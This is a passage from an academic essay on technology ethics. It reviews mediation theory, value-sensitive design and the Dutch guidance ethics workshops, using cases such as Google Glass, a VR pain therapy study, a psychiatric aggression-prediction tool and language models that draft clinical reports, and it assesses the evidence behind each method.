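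This answers the charge that VSD has no place for value change, but Smits and her colleagues also criticize VSD in practice, saying that designers rarely study how a new technology affects its users' values. An interactional theory does not help a team that lists values, builds the product and never goes back to the users. The remedy is more empirical work, which VSD already allows for, so the dispute is more about when to do the research than about principle.

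### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

Going back to users after a product is finished may be too late. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known. Olya Kudina and Verbeek (2019) added that early on we also don't know how the technology will change the values we later judge it by.

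They looked for a middle way in the public reaction to Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, with a camera and a small display. They read online discussions of the device to learn what people meant by privacy. They found people expressing new meanings of privacy in response to Glass, and concluded that such discussions allow a modest form of anticipation based on evidence rather than invented scenarios. Ozkaramanli and colleagues class the study with approaches that detect present concerns early enough to inform design.

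The method needs few resources and can begin before a product is in wide use. But people can comment on a device they have never worn, so their comments are evidence of their expectations as much as of the effects of use. It is also hard to distinguish a new meaning of privacy from an old one that nobody had needed to put into words. That would require comparing the comments with what similar people said before Glass appeared. Kudina's later book on the subject, *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, includes a chapter on a method for closely studying how individuals interpret their experience.

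### Values that Matter

Merlijn Smits combined mediation theory and VSD in a master's thesis that Verbeek supervised, *How to design for well-being?* (Smits, 2018). She called the resulting method Values that Matter. Designers first establish which values matter in the setting, then work out how the technology affects them, and finally relate those values to the users. Smits wanted designers to promote well-being both as an objective list of goods, adapted to the project, and as users' own sense of how well their lives were going.

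Her case was ViSi Mobile, a device that continuously measures the vital signs of hospital patients. In 2018, the Radboud university hospital in Nijmegen was introducing it to replace the separate measurements that nurses made on their rounds. The device was already technically and economically feasible, so Smits examined how it would affect the well-being of patients, nurses, doctors and relatives, and ended with a redesign. She also used the case to improve the method, and listed what still needed work, including how to weigh well-being against cost and how to make better use of mediation theory.

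Smits, Ludden and colleagues, including Verbeek, published the method in *Values that Matter* (2022), again using the redesign of continuous monitoring as the example. They present it as a way to evaluate a technology's moral influence during design and to design for that influence responsibly. The case shows that a team can carry out the steps on a real medical device. Finding out whether the redesign serves patients better would require comparing it with the original in use.

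The pain study that Smits and van Goor published with Verbeek and others in the same year is more informative about value change, because the researchers interviewed people before and after they used a technology. They asked 20 patients with chronic low-back pain, 17 of them women, to use a virtual-reality program at home every day for four weeks. In the program, patients travelled through the body in a spaceship, learned how pain works and played games such as shooting away insects that stood for their pain. The researchers interviewed 17 of the patients beforehand and all 20 afterwards.

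Before using the headset, the patients cared about six values in connection with their pain: health, self-perception, safety, hope, autonomy and social comfort. Afterwards the researchers found the same six and four more: privacy, accessibility, sensory comfort and spatial comfort. The patients still defined the values the same way, but they experienced them differently and had changed their minds about what the values required. Sleeping well became part of health, for example, and independence from technology became part of autonomy. More than half felt more in control of their pain. But five objected to the program's message that the brain often causes chronic pain, which they took to mean that they were making it up. Three felt unsafe because they could not perceive the room around them, and two of them played only when alone with the doors locked. The researchers recommended letting users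 see the room without taking off the headset.

These results support a moderate view of value change. After four weeks with a new technology, patients wanted different things from it and experienced their values differently, but they still meant the same things by health and safety. The four additions are also smaller changes than they appear. Privacy came up when the interviewers asked about a dashboard that let others monitor use of the headset, and no patient thought it had done any harm. Sensory comfort covered complaints such as fogged lenses, and the researchers do not regard it as a moral value. The sample was small, and one researcher analyzed all the interviews.

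The study also bears on anticipation by imagination. Earlier writers had speculated that patients who felt stronger in a virtual world would be disappointed on returning to their own bodies. The researchers did not find this disappointment, and some patients carried what they had learned into daily life. Overall, the interviews revealed more benefits and fewer dangers than the speculative literature had. This comparison gives designers a reason to test their guesses on a prototype. It does not show that Verbeek's method would have failed, because the earlier literature was not a mediation analysis of this particular program.

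Smits and her colleagues do not want interviews to replace ethical reflection, because users may overlook values that deserve attention. Ozkaramanli and colleagues warn that if "values" means whatever stakeholders happen to value, a design team could end up serving racism or profit alone. They want designers to balance stakeholders' values against ones that can be defended on ethical grounds, such as fairness and safety.

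## 2019 to 2026: guidance ethics and the design of AI systems

The augmented CTA of 2006 was a forerunner of the guidance ethics approach, a workshop in which the people affected by a technology discuss how to use it well in a particular setting. Verbeek developed the approach with Daniël Tijink of ECP, the Dutch Platform for the Information Society, and a working group of companies, public bodies and academics. *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek* (Verbeek and Tijink, 2019) illustrates it with four cases: an AI tool in psychiatry, Facebook's newsfeed, a robot that feeds people with disabilities, and a government project that searches data for signs of organized crime.

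### From judging to guiding

Verbeek and Tijink object to treating ethics as a test that a technology passes or fails, because they think nobody can judge a technology from outside. The ethical-constructive assessment of 2015 rests on the same reason. The main question in ECP's *Guidance ethics approach*, a short English introduction, is therefore how to deal responsibly with our connections to technology. For the feeding robot, Verbeek and Tijink would ask how to design and use it starting from the values of care, rather than first asking whether people may hand the care of vulnerable people to machines.

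They also want participants to discuss benefits as seriously as harms. A discussion of only the loss of human contact would miss that a resident with a feeding robot can eat alone again, at his or her own pace. They expect improvement to continue indefinitely in small steps.

A session has three phases. The details below come partly from Tijink, in *Handleiding voor AI in de zorg*, a manual for healthcare organizations.

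1. **Case.** An expert explains the setting, the problem and the technology, without giving an opinion.
2. **Dialogue.** Participants name the actors, including people who are affected but never use the technology. Each participant then spends five minutes writing down possible effects, good and bad. The moderators infer values from these effects. If someone says "they know everything about me," for example, they write down privacy. The group chooses the three values it finds most relevant.
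3. **Options for action.** Three subgroups look for ways to serve those values by changing the technology, its environment or people's behavior.

A designer can change the technology itself, for example by giving a crowd-monitoring drone a camera whose resolution is too low to recognize faces. When cars arrived, towns changed the environment by adding sidewalks and traffic rules, and drivers changed their behavior by taking lessons.

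The workshop leaves out the part of Verbeek's 2006 procedure in which participants were to ask what a product would amplify, reduce, invite and inhibit. Instead they simply list effects, perhaps sorted as direct or indirect, or by whether they fall on individuals, organizations or society. This makes it easier for a patient or nurse to join in, but it also means that a successful workshop is not evidence that mediation analysis works.

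### The Utrecht risk estimate

The psychiatric case comes from UMC Utrecht, a university hospital where staff report hundreds of incidents of verbal or physical aggression a year. The hospital was studying a tool that converts anonymized clinical texts, such as intake and incident reports, into a mathematical form. The tool then uses machine learning to estimate the chance that a patient will become aggressive within, say, thirty days. Staff could use the estimate to choose a precaution together with the patient, such as medication, more exercise or a relative staying overnight. In 2019 the hospital had tested the tool but not yet introduced it.

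Verbeek and Tijink report that the tool predicted aggression slightly better than the questionnaires staff filled in to predict it, and considerably better than the staff's subjective judgment. A test at a large mental health institution gave similarly good results. They give no figures, so we cannot tell how many patients with a high score would never have become aggressive.

The case illustrates amplification and invitation well, although Verbeek and Tijink do not analyze it in those terms. The relation is hermeneutic, because a nurse has to interpret a probability. The score amplifies what earlier staff thought worth writing down, such as a previous outburst, and reduces what nobody recorded, such as a noisy corridor or a colleague's brusque tone just before the outburst. Staff may then see a patient as dangerous even if the patient has done nothing that day. The score invites early intervention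 and inhibits waiting. It is also multistable, since one ward could use it to offer exercise and another to decide who gets a sedative.

The table sets one of their proposals of each kind beside an option that follows from this analysis.

| Kind of option | Proposed by Verbeek and Tijink | Further illustration, not from their text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Staff see the score only after entering their own assessment | The tool also shows notes about what has calmed the patient before |
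| Environment | A "red button" lets a patient or relative have the score set aside | The ward agrees that a high score leads first to a conversation with the patient |
| People | Staff learn to explain the tool as they would explain an MRI scan | Nurses record what happened on the ward before an incident, as well as what the patient did |

Their first proposal is meant to stop psychiatrists from trusting the tool blindly. They also want every decision to rest on both the professional's judgment and the tool's prediction, but they do not say which should prevail when the two conflict. That is a hard question if the tool does predict considerably better than the professional.

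Using the tool would also make it harder to evaluate. If staff give extra attention to a patient with a high score and nothing happens, they may have prevented an incident, or there may have been none to prevent. Results gathered before staff act on the scores cannot establish how well the tool will work once they do.

### The 2020 pilots

In 2020 the Dutch health ministry asked ECP to validate the approach, with a focus on AI. ECP ran three pilots that year. The best documented took place on 1 July at LUMC, the university medical center in Leiden. ECP's *Verslag van de workshop The Box en AI* (2020) describes it in detail.

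Patients recovering from a heart attack took home a box with a blood pressure monitor, a scale, a step counter and an ECG recorder. They could now take measurements every day, instead of having them taken only at four hospital checkups a year. About 300 patients were sending in more data than the specialist nurses could keep up with, so the hospital was training an algorithm to advise which data to look at first.

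Sixteen people met on Zoom for three hours. They included a cardiologist, a data scientist, two specialist nurses, two patients, a representative of the national patients' federation and three ministry officials. They listed twelve positive and fourteen negative effects. Some wondered whether staff would still see the patient behind all the data, and whether patients would become too occupied with their illness. The second worry resembles Verbeek's 2013 prediction about people with COPD, and the participants reached it without working through his categories.

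The group chose quality of care, efficiency and autonomy from a list of seventeen values. Its options included letting patients use the box without the algorithm, having nurses check some patients at random as well as those the algorithm picked out, and waiting to introduce it until there was proof that care would be at least as good as before. Other options conflicted with each other. One subgroup preferred too many warnings to too few, although the hospital wanted the algorithm because nurses already had too much to look at. The subgroup mentioned alert fatigue, but the workshop had no step for deciding how many warnings would be too many.

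The woman who brought the case said she was already taking some of the points into account, but that others, such as letting patients choose whether the model would assess them, were new to her. Her comment is the best evidence from Leiden that a session can add something to a design. In the closing round, every participant spoke well of the method, and the patients and nurses said they hoped the hospital would act on the results.

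The other two pilots took place in November. At the Trimbos Institute, a Dutch mental health institute, participants discussed a tool that shows a patient's progress halfway through treatment and predicts the rest from the most similar earlier patients. They feared that a poor prognosis could become self-fulfilling, and that patients might answer questionnaires differently to influence it. Siza, a disability care organization, was planning to use algorithms and sensors to monitor residents at night, which employees did mainly by listening through microphones. Participants expected residents to gain privacy, but worried that the system would miss sounds a listener would have caught. Tijink reports that everyone welcomed a suggestion to let parents sit in with the night monitoring staff, but he does not say in his summaries how many people attended either session.

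Tijink concludes that the approach worked excellently in all three cases. But he developed the method, and he and Aldert de Jongste, who worked on the manual with him, had moderated the Leiden session. The participants gave their favorable opinions aloud, in front of the moderators and their hosts. This shows that people liked the sessions, which matters for a method that depends on their cooperation. To find out whether the sessions improved care, someone would have to check later which options the organizations had adopted and what difference these made.

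### Later studies

Researchers have since used the approach in published studies, mainly to learn about a technology rather than to test the method. Siebelink, van Dam and colleagues (2024), in *Action Opportunities to Pursue Responsible Digital Care for People With Intellectual Disabilities*, held workshops on a cooking app, a stress app and a social robot. The 26 participants identified 232 effects, 33 values and 156 options. The workshops generated plenty of ideas, but the data came from the sessions themselves, so the study did not measure whether anyone's care improved. The study was also not independent, because ECP's staff led the workshops and one of the researchers, Brigitte Boon, had belonged to the 2019 working group. Siebelink and colleagues think that ethical frameworks drawn up in advance are an essential complement to the workshops.

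Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, came closer to independent use. They were planning AI tools to detect kidney damage caused by medicines, and held two workshops, with 17 and 13 participants. ECP moderated the first, but the researchers moderated the second, which suggests that others can run the method without its developers. They also reviewed 25 publications and presented preliminary findings at the second workshop, a sensible precaution because a group may overlook a problem already well known elsewhere. Krom describes two further workshops, on an AI tool for managing heart risk in general practice, which the researchers recorded and transcribed in full. Transcripts would let outsiders check how moderators get from what people say to a list of values. But none of these studies compared guidance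 ethics with another way of holding the same discussion.

### Whether to use a technology at all

Verbeek and Tijink ask how to use a technology before asking whether to use it, because a yes-or-no debate tends to leave possible improvements undiscussed. They anticipate the objection that people who start this way may never ask whether to use the technology at all. They write that if a technology proves incompatible with our values, the conclusion should be that it is better not to use it.

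The results in Leiden partly support them. The participants agreed on conditions under which the hospital should withhold the algorithm, and on a way for individual patients to refuse it. A simple vote for or against the algorithm might not have produced either agreement.

Still, the format makes it hard to reject a plan outright. The third phase has subgroups for the technology, the environment and people, but none for doing without the technology. Tijink tells moderators to spend time on the how-question at the start, because they may have to return to it if the conversation strays. The organization that plans to use the technology also usually calls the meeting. In 2025 academics in the Netherlands published an open letter urging universities to stop adopting AI uncritically. They were not replying to Verbeek, but people who share their doubts would need a meeting where rejection is on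 the agenda from the start. Moderators could partly meet this need by asking, before the third phase, what finding would make the organization drop its plan.

Verbeek's reluctance to start with a verdict also shapes his view of the larger fears about AI. In *De techniek staat voor iets*, Tijink and Verbeek discuss warnings by the physicist Stephen Hawking and, in 2023, the historian Yuval Harari that AI could escape human control. They accept that there are good reasons to worry about technology, and mention facial recognition and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. But they think such warnings rest on a mistaken picture of people and technology as opponents, and they write that seeing technology as a force for us to control means chasing an illusion.

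This goes too far if it means that control does not matter. A psychiatric ward and its software may shape each other, but the ward must still be able to overrule the software, which is what the red button in the Utrecht case was for. Whether people will always be able to overrule more capable systems is a technical and political question, and the fact that people and technology influence each other does not answer it.

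### Who takes part

Mithun Bantwal Rao and colleagues had already criticized mediation theory's treatment of power in 2015, and the workshops make the issue more pressing. In the chapter *Postphenomenology and Ethics* (2023), Verbeek explains that guidance ethics takes its normative content from the people who follow the approach. If so, the outcome depends heavily on who they are. In the study by Siebelink and colleagues, only two of the 26 participants were people with intellectual disabilities or their representatives. Both attended the session on the cooking app, which left none in the sessions on the stress app and the robot.

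The 2019 working group raises the same concern. Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and the telecom company KPN each had a member, as did several ministries and the national police. The 26 listed members include no one from a patients' organization, trade union or civil liberties group. Facebook's member supplied the newsfeed case. Verbeek and Tijink note that engagement is an important factor in ranking posts, and that giving people what they want can push sensational posts upward. The options they list include removing fake accounts, ranking clickbait lower, working with fact-checkers, preparing a law on political advertising and teaching media literacy. None would remove engagement as a basis for ranking or let users switch the ranking off. One would expect such omissions from a group that included the company but not its critics, though they don't show that Facebook influenced the list, and Verbeek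 and Tijink take responsibility for the text themselves.

They acknowledge imbalances of power, noting that platforms tend toward monopoly and that patients have little influence as customers because insurers do the buying. They see a role for government in setting conditions, though they find legislation slow and imprecise. Tijink's manual also has good rules for the session. Everybody gets the same speaking time in the first round, the report does not attribute remarks to named people, and moderators ask the group to consider the views of those who are absent.

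Such rules may help a patient contradict a cardiologist, but they have no effect on a company that doesn't attend or an organization that never submits its most controversial system for discussion. Those cases require laws and regulators, and Tijink and Verbeek devote a later chapter to policy, with the European AI Act as an example. Guidance ethics is more convincing as a supplement to laws and regulation than as the democratic procedure that Verbeek found lacking in 2006.

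### Language models

A third difficulty is that Verbeek and Tijink insist on discussing a concrete technology in a concrete setting, and general-purpose AI has no single setting. They consider "robotics" too general a subject and a robot with a particular serial number too specific, while feeding robots in a disability care institution are about right. The same large language model, however, can help with a school essay, a legal contract or a letter to a patient. Facebook's newsfeed already posed a version of this problem, and Verbeek and Tijink remark that it matters whether the user is 13, 35 or 80.

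Their approach still works if people examine one use of a model at a time. Tijink (2024) lists a session at LUMC on generative AI that writes reports of conversations between doctors and patients. To illustrate, an ordinary test of such a system would compare the report with the conversation and count the mistakes. Someone using mediation theory would also ask how the consultation changes. A doctor who no longer has to type can look at the patient. The doctor may also start saying findings aloud so that the software picks them up, and the patient will then hear them, much as expectant parents see the ultrasound screen. A report based on speech amplifies what people say and reduces hesitation, silence and gesture. A finished draft invites approval and inhibits the thinking that some doctors do while they write.

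This last effect is easier to overlook than the corresponding one with older instruments. A thermometer obviously converts warmth into a number, but a report drafted by a language model looks just like one the doctor might have written. Maris and colleagues found concern about overreliance on AI output, and about patient data losing their context when researchers reuse them. The two problems could compound each other. If a language model drafted the notes on a psychiatric ward, a tool like the one in Utrecht would estimate a patient's risk partly from what another system had selected as important. All this is conjecture, but a hospital could test much of it by comparing consultations and notes with and without the software.

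Examining one use at a time does not deal with changes after release. Verbeek and Tijink expect technology to keep adapting to what people say they need. But the supplier of a language model can update it for reasons unrelated to the hospital, and the reports might become shorter or sound more certain without anyone there choosing this. The hospital could keep a set of recorded conversations, run them through the software after every update, and call the group together again if the reports change noticeably.

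The supplier also makes choices that affect every setting, such as how readily the model agrees with its user or expresses uncertainty. Participants in a Leiden workshop can ask for a different default, but they have no authority over the supplier, and people who use the same model in schools or law firms may want something else. Developers could hold sessions on several contrasting uses before release and look for effects that recur across them.
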